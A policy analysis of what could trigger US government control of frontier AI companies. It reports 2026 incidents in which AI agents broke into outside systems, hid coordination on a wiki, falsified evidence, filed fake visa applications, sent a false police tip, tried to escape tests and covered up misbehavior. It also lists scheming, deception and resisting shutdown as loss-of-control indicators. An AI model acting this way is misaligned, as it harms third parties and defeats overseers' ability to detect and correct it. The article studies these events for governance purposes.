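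| 4 August | Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions online in a test by Britain's AISI | Anthropic began an analysis and planned an independent review |
| 4 September | OpenAI agents took over a small German wiki and used it as a message board | OpenAI confirmed the incident |
| September | Claude had broken into another organization's system in January | METR investigated all four of Anthropic's break-ins |
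| Late September | OpenAI agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users, breached an Australian government website and tried to hack US government sites | OpenAI paused training of its most capable models |
| 9 October | Anthropic models had submitted 20 US visa applications and sent Philadelphia police a false homicide tip | The White House ordered AI companies to report incidents immediately |

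Infosecurity Magazine covered the wiki incident, and Axios reported the late September cases. Axios also found that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of incidents, most of which were not known to have caused real-world harm. That total is a poor measure of danger because it includes tests in which companies deliberately provoked misbehavior, and because the companies run so many tests that even rare misbehavior produces many incidents. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, tried to escape in 1.5% of runs in an experiment where it couldn't finish the task any other way. At that rate, a million runs would produce 15,000 attempts.

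These incidents were weak focusing events. Nobody is publicly known to have been physically hurt, and few people had heard of the victims. Officials and the public also learned of most cases only when a company chose to disclose them, sometimes months later. In October METR warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehavior, which could lengthen these delays.

The cause was disputed too. Ordinary safety rules should fix a badly sealed test environment, but if models are willing to do harm to finish a task, better seals help only until a model finds a gap. Anthropic thinks both problems contributed. It deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed exercises that rewarded cheating, and that model attacked outside systems in simulations. Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree in the same simulations. This is fairly good evidence that flawed training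 can produce such behavior, though Anthropic doesn't claim flawed training fully explains the real incidents.

### A minor incident and a firm order

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the Hugging Face break-in the most severe incident the company had seen. Yet the government responded most firmly eleven weeks later, after a much milder case. Anthropic told the State Department on 8 October that a test model had submitted one visa application in May and 19 in August through a public web form. The department had processed none of them, and nobody had hacked its systems.

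The next day the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, the White House group chaired by intelligence director Jay Clayton, told all AI companies to disclose incidents immediately and repair the damage. They called this "a critical national security obligation" that was "not optional" (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). Gold described the order as a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over the companies (2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*).

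Kingdon's theory helps explain the mismatch. By October officials had seen a series of incidents, so the visa applications confirmed an existing fear. This time the government was a victim, and it had created a group to handle such problems only five days earlier. If the events had come in a different order, the Hugging Face incident might well have prompted the same demand.

The Force assigned Emil Michael, the Pentagon undersecretary who had led the failed contract talks with Anthropic, to build the reporting system. The system should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and ways around safeguards (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Compulsory reporting is only level 1 on the scale of control, but here a defense official would run it.

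It is unclear how binding the order is. Curi and colleagues found no stated penalty for ignoring it, and Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, points out that the Force has no budget or authority from Congress. The Force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting on 15 October. Stan counts the Force's 120 days from that meeting, which would put its deadline at about 12 February 2027.

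### The civilian response

The Federal Trade Commission, a consumer regulator, confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. The inquiry also covers METR, a nonprofit that tests models. The same day, METR's president gave the Senate written testimony about the Hugging Face break-in and similar risks across the industry.

The FTC's inquiry probably began before the incidents became public, though it looks like a response to them. Capelouto and Gold (2026), in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*, reported that it started before an unreleased OpenAI model went rogue, presumably in the July break-in. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* dates the start to the summer. Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026) cites a newspaper report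 that the inquiry had been going on for months. The break-in therefore seems to have happened too late to be the original cause.

It may still have changed what the FTC was looking for. On 14 October the agency sent OpenAI and Anthropic legal demands of more than 50 pages each for documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing and privacy, Axios reported. It also planned to make senior executives testify. These powers to compel documents and testimony are stronger than those the Force has shown so far, and a civilian agency holds them. But Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman running the consumer inquiry, is also one of the four leaders of the Force, which the head of national intelligence chairs.

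By the end of August, about 1,337 people had signed a statement from AI companies' employees that asked the government to help pace automated AI development. They argued that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. The signers included the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence.

Clark's *Import AI 467* puts the statement under the line "After the warning shots come the pleas". But the statement doesn't mention the agent incidents, and the reason it gives is fear of runaway AI research. The signers asked for the means to slow development. They didn't demand that anyone slow it yet, and they didn't name an agency to take charge.

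Members of Congress had introduced the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act by August. The Center for American Progress described both as early attempts to deal with frontier AI risks and the president's power over models. It wanted Congress to consider letting the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to public disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Even bills that stall can become important later, because a disaster gives legislators a reason to look for something they can pass quickly, and whether that proposal contains those limits could matter more than the disaster itself.

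### What brings in a security agency

A hostile actor seems to be neither necessary nor sufficient for national-security control. Chinese state-backed hackers used Claude in a spying campaign in 2025, but the US government did not take control of Anthropic. The anthrax letters were a deadly attack, yet Congress gave the resulting powers to civilian departments. No hostile actor was behind the visa applications, but a Pentagon official still got the reporting system. An attack by a foreign state would certainly involve the armed forces, but they could retaliate against that state without running an American AI company.

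The case for a continuing threat is somewhat stronger. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, thousands of software flaws were still open to attack, and the NSA soon gained a role in evaluating such models. The visa applications had stopped before the government learned of them, but officials may have seen the whole series of incidents as the threat.

A program that kept spreading would be a much clearer test. Clark describes a prototype that uses an open-weight model to spread between computers. Researchers at the University of Toronto and other institutions built it, and about 37% of its attempts at a full attack succeeded in the laboratory. It runs on the machines it infects, so no AI company could switch it off. If something similar escaped, the government would need people who could find and stop it on many networks at once. Both the NSA and the civilian cyber-defense agency have such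 people, and which one led might depend on whether the outbreak came from abroad.

Secret evidence could exclude civilians more directly. If an incident harms a classified network, or the proof comes from intercepted messages, only people with clearances can investigate. In most of the 2026 agent incidents, however, the evidence was in company records, which the FTC can demand without classifying them, and the companies published much of it themselves.

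The Force already existed and an intelligence director chaired it, which explains the October order better than any of the three does. In the history of radio and cryptography, too, the agency already involved usually gained the new power. But the October order is only one case, and the president might choose differently after a disaster with many deaths.

### The outages of November

Between 11 and 17 November, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the NSA. A network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. Many people suspected AI, because the flaws in PHP had alarmed website owners weeks earlier and companies had spent months describing agents that broke into other people's systems.

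Officials and the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were linked or caused by a cyberattack, according to the Associated Press' *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026). Microsoft said AI had not caused its outage. But AI was indirectly connected to the outages, because organizations were hurrying to repair flaws that AI had found, and hasty repairs can break things. Clayton's office gave that explanation for the NSA's outage.

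The outages were much better focusing events than the agent incidents because they did real harm, affected people everywhere, and became known to everyone at once. But their cause was unclear. If officials had acted on their first suspicion, they might have imposed controls on AI companies for failures those companies didn't cause. The most useful remedy might instead be more time and staff for testing repairs.

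The NSA's outage also shows the problem with secret evidence. The public has to rely on the intelligence director's account of the outage, whereas thousands of customers and engineers can compare Microsoft's explanation with what they saw. The official explanation of the NSA's outage gave the agency no argument for more power, which makes it easier to believe.

### Whether a takeover needs a catastrophe

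The Cairo Review counts a crisis among the few things that could lead to hard nationalization. Lower levels of control do not require a large disaster, though people sometimes claim that nothing less would make Washington take control. Commerce blocked two Anthropic models in June over what attackers might do with them, and the Force issued its reporting order after 20 unprocessed visa applications.

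No incident in 2026 led beyond level 2, so the claim could still be true of a state-run project. But even a catastrophe might not lead to one. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The civilian Nuclear Regulatory Commission stayed in charge and tightened its rules, and the industry set up its own inspection body. If an American company's model caused an accident, voters might similarly want the government to restrict or shut down the technology, and officials might not want to own it.

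An attack that revealed a rival's superior AI would be a stronger reason for a merged project than an accident caused by a careless company, since the government would want to catch up. The number of deaths may therefore matter less than whether people blame a company or a foreign state. Nobody can test this yet, because no AI system has caused a disaster on that scale.

### Telling a trigger from a pretext

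The opposite worry is that officials who want more power will use a small incident to get it. The Center for American Progress fears this partly because of the administration's quarrels with Anthropic. But a plan that officials wrote before the incident is weak evidence of bad faith. In Kingdon's account, most reforms adopted after a disaster had been proposed before it, and the Senate subcommittee had finished its radio bill before the Titanic sank.

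Better evidence comes from what officials do with the power:

- whether it would have prevented the incident or limited the harm
- whether they apply it equally to every company with the same problem
- whether a court, an inspector general or Congress can examine the evidence
- whether it ends or shrinks once the danger has passed

By these standards, the October order looks mostly like a genuine response. Anthropic had found the incidents in late September and told the State Department in October, so a demand for faster notice addresses a real failure. The order also covers every AI company. But it has no stated end date, and the officials who issued it cited no law that a company could ask a court to interpret.

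The choice of the Pentagon is harder to explain, because the civilian cyber-defense agency already collects companies' reports of cyberattacks. Michael may have been chosen for his technical staff or because he was one of the Force's leaders. But he also wrote the memo that called Anthropic a security risk. If his office punishes Anthropic for delays it excuses at OpenAI or xAI, that would be strong evidence of a pretext.

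## Which triggers can be seen in advance

Public test scores show hacking ability growing over months, but a foreign agency could copy a model's weights without anyone noticing. Intelligence analysts have faced a similar problem since the late 1940s, when they began watching for preparations for a surprise attack. Much of their method, called indications and warning, also applies to AI.

### How analysts watch for an attack

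Around 1948, US intelligence agencies began listing the steps the Soviet Union would have to take, or probably would take, before starting a war, such as calling up reserves and moving ammunition forward. Grabo explains in *Anticipating Surprise* (2002) that analysts drew these steps from logic, history, a country's military doctrine, and its behavior in recent crises. They then looked for each step and revised their view of the danger as evidence arrived.

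*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) applies the method to AI. It uses "indicator" for a step that analysts expect in theory and "indication" for evidence that the step is happening.

Grabo, who worked on warning for the US government for about thirty years, acknowledges that even a major crisis may involve only a small fraction of the steps on a list, and that agencies detect only some of those. The order of the steps can also mislead. Some of the Soviet units that invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968 had been at the border since early May, whereas in 1956 the Soviet army completed its preparations for crushing the Hungarian revolt within a few days. The items on a list therefore produce a warning only when someone judges what they mean together and convinces a decision-maker. By Grabo's account, analysts using this method correctly forecast the North Korean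 attack of 1950, but almost nobody believed them.

That defense comes from a practitioner in the field. A RAND review found that US agencies had made little effort to check whether structured techniques of this general kind improve analysis.

Someone also has to watch for the triggers on a list. From 1950 to 1975, the United States had an interagency Watch Committee that looked for signs of war. For AI, Clark summarizes in *Import AI 473* a research agenda on pacing progress that still treats who should watch for signals, and whom they should tell, as an open question. A counterterrorism veteran argues in the Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026) that the signs are often visible but nobody puts them together in a way that prompts action.

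### How much one sign should change a forecast

Bayes' rule gives the size of the revision. *Bayes Theorem for Analysis*, an article published by the CIA, recommends it for strategic warning because the analyst's task is to weigh one hypothesis, such as an imminent attack, against another. The same rule can weigh whether the government is about to tighten its control of AI:

P(T | S) = P(S | T) × P(T) ÷ [P(S | T) × P(T) + P(S | not T) × P(not T)]

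Suppose control tightens in 10% of comparable periods, and a particular sign appears before the tightening in 60% of those periods and also appears in 15% of the periods without tightening. These figures are illustrative, because nobody has enough history to measure them.

In 200 such periods, control would tighten in 20, and the sign would appear before control tightened in 12 of those. It would also appear in 27 of the other 180. The sign would therefore appear in 39 periods, 12 of which end in tighter control, so seeing it raises the probability of tighter control from 10% to about 31%. If the sign doesn't appear, the probability falls to about 5%.

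The result depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. If the sign appeared in 30% of quiet periods instead of 15%, seeing it would raise the probability only to 18%. If it appeared in 5%, the probability would rise to 57%. A second sign that was independent and equally informative would raise the probability from 31% to 64%. But two newspaper stories based on the same official's remark are one sign, and counting them twice would make an observer far too confident.

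An event with a 31% probability will most likely not happen. Zlotnick observes in *A Theorem for Prediction* that evidence seldom settles a question and usually only makes a hypothesis more or less likely. A company might sensibly prepare for a delayed launch at 31%, but a newspaper that announced a takeover every time the probability was 31% would be wrong more than two-thirds of the time. Grabo's *Warning Intelligence* lists this "cry-wolf syndrome" among the hazards of issuing warnings.

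### The six triggers compared

The ratings below are judgments based mostly on events in 2025 and 2026. A false alarm is a sign that appears but is not followed reasonably soon by the trigger.

| Trigger | What people can measure beforehand | Who sees it first | Lead time | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive cyber capability | Scores on simulated networks, exploits built in tests | The company, then government testers, then the public | Months for the trend, little for a sudden jump | Moderate |
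| Weapons uplift | Written tests, trials with novices | The company, and agencies with secret weapons knowledge | Possibly years, but vague | High |
| Theft of model weights | Weak security, attempted break-ins | The company or an intelligence agency, often afterwards | Usually none | High |
| Military use | Contract terms, dependence on one supplier | The Pentagon and the company | Weeks or months for a dispute, little for a rival's success | High |
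| Automated AI research | Pace of improvement, including unreleased models | The company, almost alone | Months for the company, less for everyone else | Uncertain |
| Major incidents | Near misses and minor incidents | The company, sometimes outside researchers | None for a particular disaster | Very high |

Cyber capability has the best public record. Anyone following the British AI Security Institute's tests could see roughly where scores were heading, but could not see the jump in models' ability to build working exploits, which became public only when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The false-alarm rating is moderate because the trend was real, but a model can score high on an undefended network well before it threatens a well-guarded target. Counts of reported software flaws, which Clark notes have risen sharply in 2026, help confirm the ability but come too late to predict it.

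Companies have been adding safeguards against weapons uplift as a precaution since May 2025, but the trigger, a model that provides real uplift, has not yet occurred. Forecasters can therefore infer almost nothing from these safeguards about when it will. Government specialists may know more, particularly about nuclear weapons, while the public waits months for trial results.

Theft is the hardest trigger to see in advance. Specialists at the Federation of American Scientists' 2025 meeting worried that AI companies had limited visibility into their own systems and might learn of an intrusion only afterwards or from someone else. Weak security is the obvious sign, but it is present almost all the time, including in quiet periods, so observing it leaves the 10% in the example at about 10%. An observer learns more from a change, such as a burst of attempted break-ins or a suspicious arrest,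 though an arrest, like that of the OpenAI engineer in October, may have nothing to do with weights.

The military-use trigger gave some warning in 2026, when seven weeks passed between Defense Secretary Hegseth's order to put "any lawful use" terms in AI contracts and the federal ban on Anthropic. But several other companies reached agreements with the Pentagon, so a forecaster who took the order as a sign of a coming ban would have been wrong about most suppliers. A rival's military success would probably give less warning, because armed forces hide their best systems until they use them.

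Insiders and outsiders can reach opposite conclusions about whether AI is speeding up AI research. According to Clark, METR looked at seven public problems, including a chess program and the training of a small language model, and found no measurable acceleration. METR's later investigation inside Anthropic found a marked speed-up. The two studies measured different things, so their findings don't contradict each other, but an official who had read only the first would have felt reassured. The false-alarm rate is uncertain because METR's estimate of the speed-up has such a wide range that an alarm based on it could go off many months early or late.

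Minor incidents are common, very few precede a disaster, and the public often hears of them late. In mid-June, OpenAI's agents left about 18,000 posts on a German wiki, mostly to help one another cheat on a task, but outside researchers made this public only in September. Grabo advises filing evidence under the date when something happened, not the date when the report arrived. By that rule, the wiki episode came before the Hugging Face break-in and was a possible warning of it, although the public heard about the break-in first.

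### A published list of warning signs

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, who work at the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, published one of the few formal lists for advanced AI in February 2026. It covers loss of control, meaning that people can no longer prevent or reverse what an AI system does. The seven indicators are:

- scheming, or secretly pursuing a goal while appearing obedient
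- manipulation of vulnerable people
- deception
- self-preservation, such as resisting shutdown
- acquiring resources without permission
- pursuing a wrong goal that happened to work in training
- gradual drift away from safe behavior

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that all seven indicators have already appeared in experiments, research or real use. In 2025, for example, a coding assistant deleted a live database against instructions and then created more than 4,000 fake user records to hide the loss. Another isolated case would therefore add little information, and it is more useful to know how often the indicators occur and how much harm they do. A scale of warning levels from 0 to 5 is meant to measure this. Level 0 means no sign anywhere, level 1 means signs only in research or controlled tests, level 3 means consistent patterns in several real deployments, and level 5 means control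 has failed and few containment options remain.

The scale is hard to apply to the most serious case so far. Clark describes the Hugging Face break-in as hundreds of OpenAI's agents working together in secret, falsifying evidence and hacking two companies. Strategic concealment and three or more indicators in one case are both marks of level 4, but the agents were in a test, which suggests level 1. Two careful readers could therefore rate the event three levels apart. A government that tied emergency powers to the scale would have to settle such questions beforehand.

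### Seeing a trigger without foreseeing the response

The Commerce Department's order of 12 June 2026 surprised the industry, even though outsiders had tracked models' hacking ability for months. The most prominent public sign had suggested the opposite, since ten days earlier Trump had signed an order disclaiming compulsory licensing. Officials had received the warning about Fable 5's safeguards privately, so outsiders could not weigh it.

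The same trigger can also produce different responses. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises in which participants advised the US government on how to react to the development of AGI. Their advice depended on how much time they thought the government had. Those who believed that the first to develop AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted more aggressive action, which would have meant bypassing normal procedures. An observer should therefore follow both models' test scores and what officials believe about a rival's progress.

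Policymakers may foresee a trigger and still not plan for it. RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* points out that they could see many of the forces behind shocks such as Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but mostly failed to plan for the hardest versions of those shocks and had to improvise. Improvised responses are harder to predict because they depend on whichever legal power is available.

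Grabo thought that an unusual military buildup was often the best single sign of an intention to attack. By analogy, an observer should look for a buildup of the government's ability to control AI companies. The mere existence of a power is a weak sign, since Commerce probably used an export-control law that Congress had passed in 2018.

| Sign of a response | Level it points to | Example | Innocent explanation |
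|---|---|---|---|
| Clearances for company staff | 3 | Anthropic's facility clearance, after 18 months of vetting | Suppliers of classified work need them anyway |
| Classified test agreements | 1 | The NSA's testing program | The tests may be voluntary and lead no further |
| Budget lines | 1 or higher | A House bill to authorize $20 million a year for Commerce's testing center | Congress may just be funding research |
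| Officials placed in companies | 3 | November's anonymous proposal for federal examiners | They may be giving temporary technical help |
| Delayed releases | 2 | OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 | The model may not be ready |

Security clearances probably give the longest notice because vetting is slow. They would be especially revealing if engineers who don't serve classified customers suddenly needed them. Budget lines also appear early, but much of the intelligence budget is secret, so the public could see Commerce's funding grow and miss a larger increase at the NSA. A delayed model release is the most direct sign, but it is the least useful for prediction because officials may already be exercising control by then.

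Public statements can also give advance warning. Ministers from the Five Eyes countries said in 2026 that they wanted "timely access to frontier models" and had discussed which model characteristics might call for extra government scrutiny. Clark notes that their earlier statements had mostly treated AI as a subject for study or a tool for criminals. The change suggests that early government access, at level 1, may spread among allies, but it is weak evidence of whether any of them would block a release.

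### What secret thresholds and unreleased models hide

The NSA's test for covered frontier models is classified. Outsiders can follow a model's public scores for hacking ability, but they can't tell how close the model is to the score that would trigger government involvement.

Unreleased models create a different gap, because the public chart omits them and so is always somewhat out of date. Suppose a company's best internal model is three months ahead of its best public one. If the length of cyber tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as the AI Security Institute estimated in February 2026, the internal model could handle tasks about 1.6 times as long. A gap of that size is tolerable when following a trend, but it is a serious problem for anyone trying to tell whether a model has just crossed a threshold.

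Outsiders sometimes learn about a capability early because the company discloses it voluntarily, as when OpenAI warned about Astra's hacking ability before releasing the model. But a company that expects a disclosure to bring in the government has a reason to phrase it carefully or delay it.

### What the law makes companies disclose

California's SB 53, the main American disclosure law in force, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and to send the state's emergency office summaries of internal risks, normally every three months, according to the National Law Review. These summaries could reveal automated AI research or dangerous hacking ability before a release, but a California State Assembly analysis says they are confidential.

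Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But the state will publish only anonymized totals, once a year starting in 2027, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025).

The definition of an incident leaves out much of what a forecaster would want to know. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) points out that a theft of weights counts only if it leads to death or injury. The theft that Aschenbrenner considers a likely trigger might therefore never have to be reported. Loss of control also counts only if it kills or injures someone. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls counts even without an injury if the deception increases catastrophic risk, and some of the agent incidents of 2026 might qualify.

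New York's RAISE Act requires developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours, but it doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027, so it offers no warning in 2026.

The European Union's AI Act gives officials earlier notice. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a general-purpose model reaching 10^25 arithmetic operations in training, or of learning that it will. That threshold is a tenth of the one in Biden's 2023 order. Companies must also report serious incidents without undue delay, and the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026. Companies that sign the act's voluntary code of practice agree to report a serious security breach, including a theft of weights, within five days. The code covers the gap in California's law, but the reports go to the Commission's AI Office, not the public.

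Under all three laws, reports go to civilian bodies, so a state emergency office or a European regulator may learn of a trigger while American voters and rival companies remain unaware. Employees could also disclose one. SB 53 protects frontier developers' employees who report serious dangers, but not contractors, whom legislators removed from the bill's protection before it passed.

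## How the speed of AI progress changes each trigger

The US government's secret framework came in early August, about four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. Whether that was quick depends on how much the models improved in the meantime. If AI research accelerates as several forecasters now expect, another four-month response could come long after the models that prompted it are out of date.

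### Who expects a fast takeoff

Takeoff speed is a separate question from when takeoff starts. Someone could expect AI to match human researchers in 2027 and then improve gradually for a decade. But the two are connected, because slower overall progress would both delay takeoff and make it slower. In *AI 2027*, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence within a year. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that progress was at 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the same transition would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. By July, newer data had raised the estimate to about 75%.

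Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, describes the dispute over the speed of AI progress in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*. Skeptics expect a shortage of computing power to slow AI research, and regulation and factory construction times to slow automation elsewhere. AI would then improve gradually over decades, as each small improvement automated more work, including chipmaking, and led to the next. Alexander expects a takeoff of about a year, because better AI researchers would get more out of the chips they already had. The scenario's writers asked human researchers how much having many AI helpers would speed up their work without extra computing power, and most said somewhat. These answers were guesses, so they are weak evidence for such a fast takeoff.

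METR's November report on Anthropic moved many people towards expecting fast AI progress, including everyone who worked on the AI Futures Project's latest forecast. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, thinks AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months, and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting.

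Among those who expect slower change, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect people and organizations to determine how fast AI's effects arrive, even if capabilities improve quickly. The technology writer Ramez Naam doubts that AI's capabilities on real work are growing as fast as the best-known charts imply.

A slow takeoff would give the government a long series of small warnings. One might justify a test, another a condition on release, and a third a security rule, so control would increase one level at a time and officials could drop measures that failed. Civilian bodies would do comparatively well because the Commerce Department's testing center would have time to hire people and learn from its mistakes, and Congress would have time to legislate. Cheng and Katzke describe roughly this scenario.

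In a one-year takeoff, Alexander thinks there would be no time for a grassroots campaign or safety legislation. The outcome would depend on a company's leaders, its safety researchers, and employees who might revolt. He also expects companies to release few new models during the explosion, because they would rather use the computing power to make faster progress. Outsiders would lose the public test scores they now rely on, and officials would hear mostly from the companies. The government could go straight to a high level of control, or it might not act in time.

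### How far behind a response arrives

Suppose the government needs L months to respond and a capability doubles every d months. By the time the response arrives, the capability has grown by this factor:

growth = 2^(L/d)

When L = 4, the capability doubles if d = 4 and grows sixteenfold if d = 1. The table applies the formula to other delays, including two from earlier technologies.

| Response | L | d = 8 months | d = 4 months | d = 1 month |
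|---|---|---|---|---|
| An order under existing powers, after a week | 0.25 | 1.02 | 1.04 | 1.2 |
| Mythos to the June order | 2 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 4 |
| Mythos to the August framework | 4 | 1.4 | 2 | 16 |
| Sputnik to the NASA law | 10 | 2.4 | 5.7 | 1,024 |
| Einstein's letter to Army control of the bomb project | 32 | 16 | 256 | 4 billion |

Growth would hit some limit before reaching the largest figures, so they aren't predictions, but they show why the type of response matters so much. Even at the fastest pace, the government could issue an order under existing powers before AI advanced much, but a new agency or law would fall far behind.

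Faster progress also makes routine test results outdated sooner. METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a model. In two weeks, capability grows by about 8% if it doubles every four months and by about 38% if it doubles every month. At the faster pace, a company could have a model twice as capable by the time the government finished examining the first one under the June order's 30 days of early access.

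The formula assumes that d stays constant, but in a fast takeoff it would shrink. If the first doubling took four months and each later doubling were about 30% shorter than the last, as in the fast case of the growth model, the capability would grow about 14-fold in ten months instead of 5.7-fold. The growth also depends on the starting date. If Anthropic had used Mythos Preview internally for three months before announcing it, the real delay would have been seven months, and the capability would have grown 3.4-fold.

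### What the doubling time measures

The best-known doubling time comes from METR's time-horizon work. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that the model is expected to complete half the time. It doesn't measure how long the model can work unsupervised. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's plot had shown this length doubling every four months, and the November update showed that some abilities were still growing exponentially. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) had given estimates of 4 and 4.5 months for the doubling time.

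The d = 4 in the example is therefore close to the published figure, and the government's response in 2026 came about one doubling late. The AI Security Institute's February estimate of 4.7 months for cyber tasks gives similar growth, 1.8-fold.

That answer changes little under different statistical assumptions. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. With a change of that size, time horizons would still grow by a factor of about 1.9 to 2.2 over four months. The horizons were much less certain than the doubling time, and one kind of systematic error could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An official could therefore know fairly well how fast the models were improving but not whether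 they had reached a particular level.

Very recent changes in pace are also hard to detect. In January, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). Within weeks, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, up from about 5 for a model released two and a half months earlier. Taken literally, those estimates imply a doubling every two months. But the 95% confidence interval for the new model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test had few tasks long enough to challenge it. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it used before the November update.

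The bigger problem is that most of the tasks are self-contained jobs in software, machine learning or cybersecurity that a computer can score. The people who set the human times also lacked the background knowledge of a regular employee. An update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended work. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

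Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from internal OpenAI and Google figures that the gap between benchmark results and real work is enormous. At 80% reliability, horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for real work and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly from June to October than the charts predict. The comparison uses extrapolated horizons, not ones METR measured directly, and the companies' figures probably depend on which tasks employees choose to hand over. Even so, if Naam's growth rates are right, d is well above four months for companies' actual research, and the government has more time than the formula gives.

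Doublings of task length also differ in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The irregularity is mostly between 2 and 30 minutes, well below the horizons of current models, so it has little effect on a calculation about 2026. A more basic limit is that nobody has shown that a model with twice the time horizon is twice as dangerous. It might be no more dangerous, or it might be the first model that can complete an attack.

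### The six triggers at two speeds

**Offensive cyber capability** comes earlier in a fast takeoff and is more likely to cause alarm. Alexander expects AI hacking to frighten people before AI bioweapons do, because coding skill improves quickly, hacking needs no laboratory supplies, and there are more hackers than would-be terrorists. Software makers and their customers can't patch flaws as fast as AI research advances, so each jump in capability would leave more flaws open at once.

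Faster progress would also make restricting the best models matter more, because the same delay would leave open-weight models further behind in ability. An open-weight model four months behind can handle tasks half as long as the best models can if task length doubles every four months, but only a sixteenth as long if it doubles every month. Alexander, assuming a lead of one or two years, concludes that open models would be irrelevant as a check on superintelligence. That lead is much longer than the recent gap in hacking ability, and open developers might speed up too.

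**Weapons uplift** becomes harder to prove. The laboratory trial with 153 novices took eight weeks, and its results came out six months later. Over those eight months, a capability that doubles every four months grows fourfold, and one that doubles every month grows 256-fold. Officials would have to rely on written tests and expert opinion instead. Growing cells and making a pathogen would take as long as before, so a different trigger would probably come first.

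Alexander sees a benefit in AI mastering hacking before bioweapons, since governments might have some rules in place by the time the second ability arrives. That depends on a slow enough takeoff. If the two abilities arrive three months apart, officials may still have only a cyber test, like the one the June order created, when AI masters bioweapons.

**Theft of model weights** matters more when a lead of a few months could be decisive, but it may become less useful as a trigger. Advanced intrusions often stay hidden for years, so officials might well not discover a theft until after a one-year takeoff had ended.

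A stolen copy also falls behind quickly. If capability doubles every month, a thief who takes 18.5 days to copy a 2-terabyte model over a slow connection gets a model about a third less capable than the company's newest version. The thief gains far more by using the model to start a similar research loop, but that takes a lot of chips. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the training recipe for a superhuman AI researcher developed in the near future, and perhaps the weights. The recipe would stay valuable longer than the weights because it shows how to build the next model.

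Fast AI progress could make **military use** either a weaker or a stronger trigger. Contract disputes like the one between Anthropic and the Pentagon would matter less, because the Pentagon's 180-day deadline for removing a supplier would span several generations of models. But a fast takeoff could leave one company so far ahead that the Pentagon had no competitor to switch to, which would make compulsion more likely.

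War also becomes a more serious possibility. Alexander describes a period in which China realizes the United States will reach superintelligence three months before it does and considers drastic action, such as strikes on American data centers. Such an attack would put the armed forces in charge of protecting the companies almost immediately, regardless of any earlier plan.

**Automated AI research** becomes almost certain as a trigger in a fast takeoff because it also causes the takeoff. It is also the least visible trigger. METR's investigation of Anthropic took eleven weeks. In that time, a capability grows about 1.5-fold at today's doubling time and nearly sixfold if it doubles every month. The speedup in AI research had already surprised specialists in 2026. Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, well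 below METR's central estimate.

**Major incidents** in a fast takeoff would be fewer in public and possibly much worse. Companies would release fewer models, so fewer customers could notice misbehavior, while models inside the company would do more of the work. The agent break-ins of 2026 accumulated over three months before the White House ordered companies to report them. In a fast takeoff, there might not be time for such a series. Investigators would also have less time to establish a cause, so officials would be more likely to act on a first suspicion.

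| Trigger | Slow takeoff | Fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive cyber capability | Repeated scares, with time to repair software | Earlier, likelier to cause alarm |
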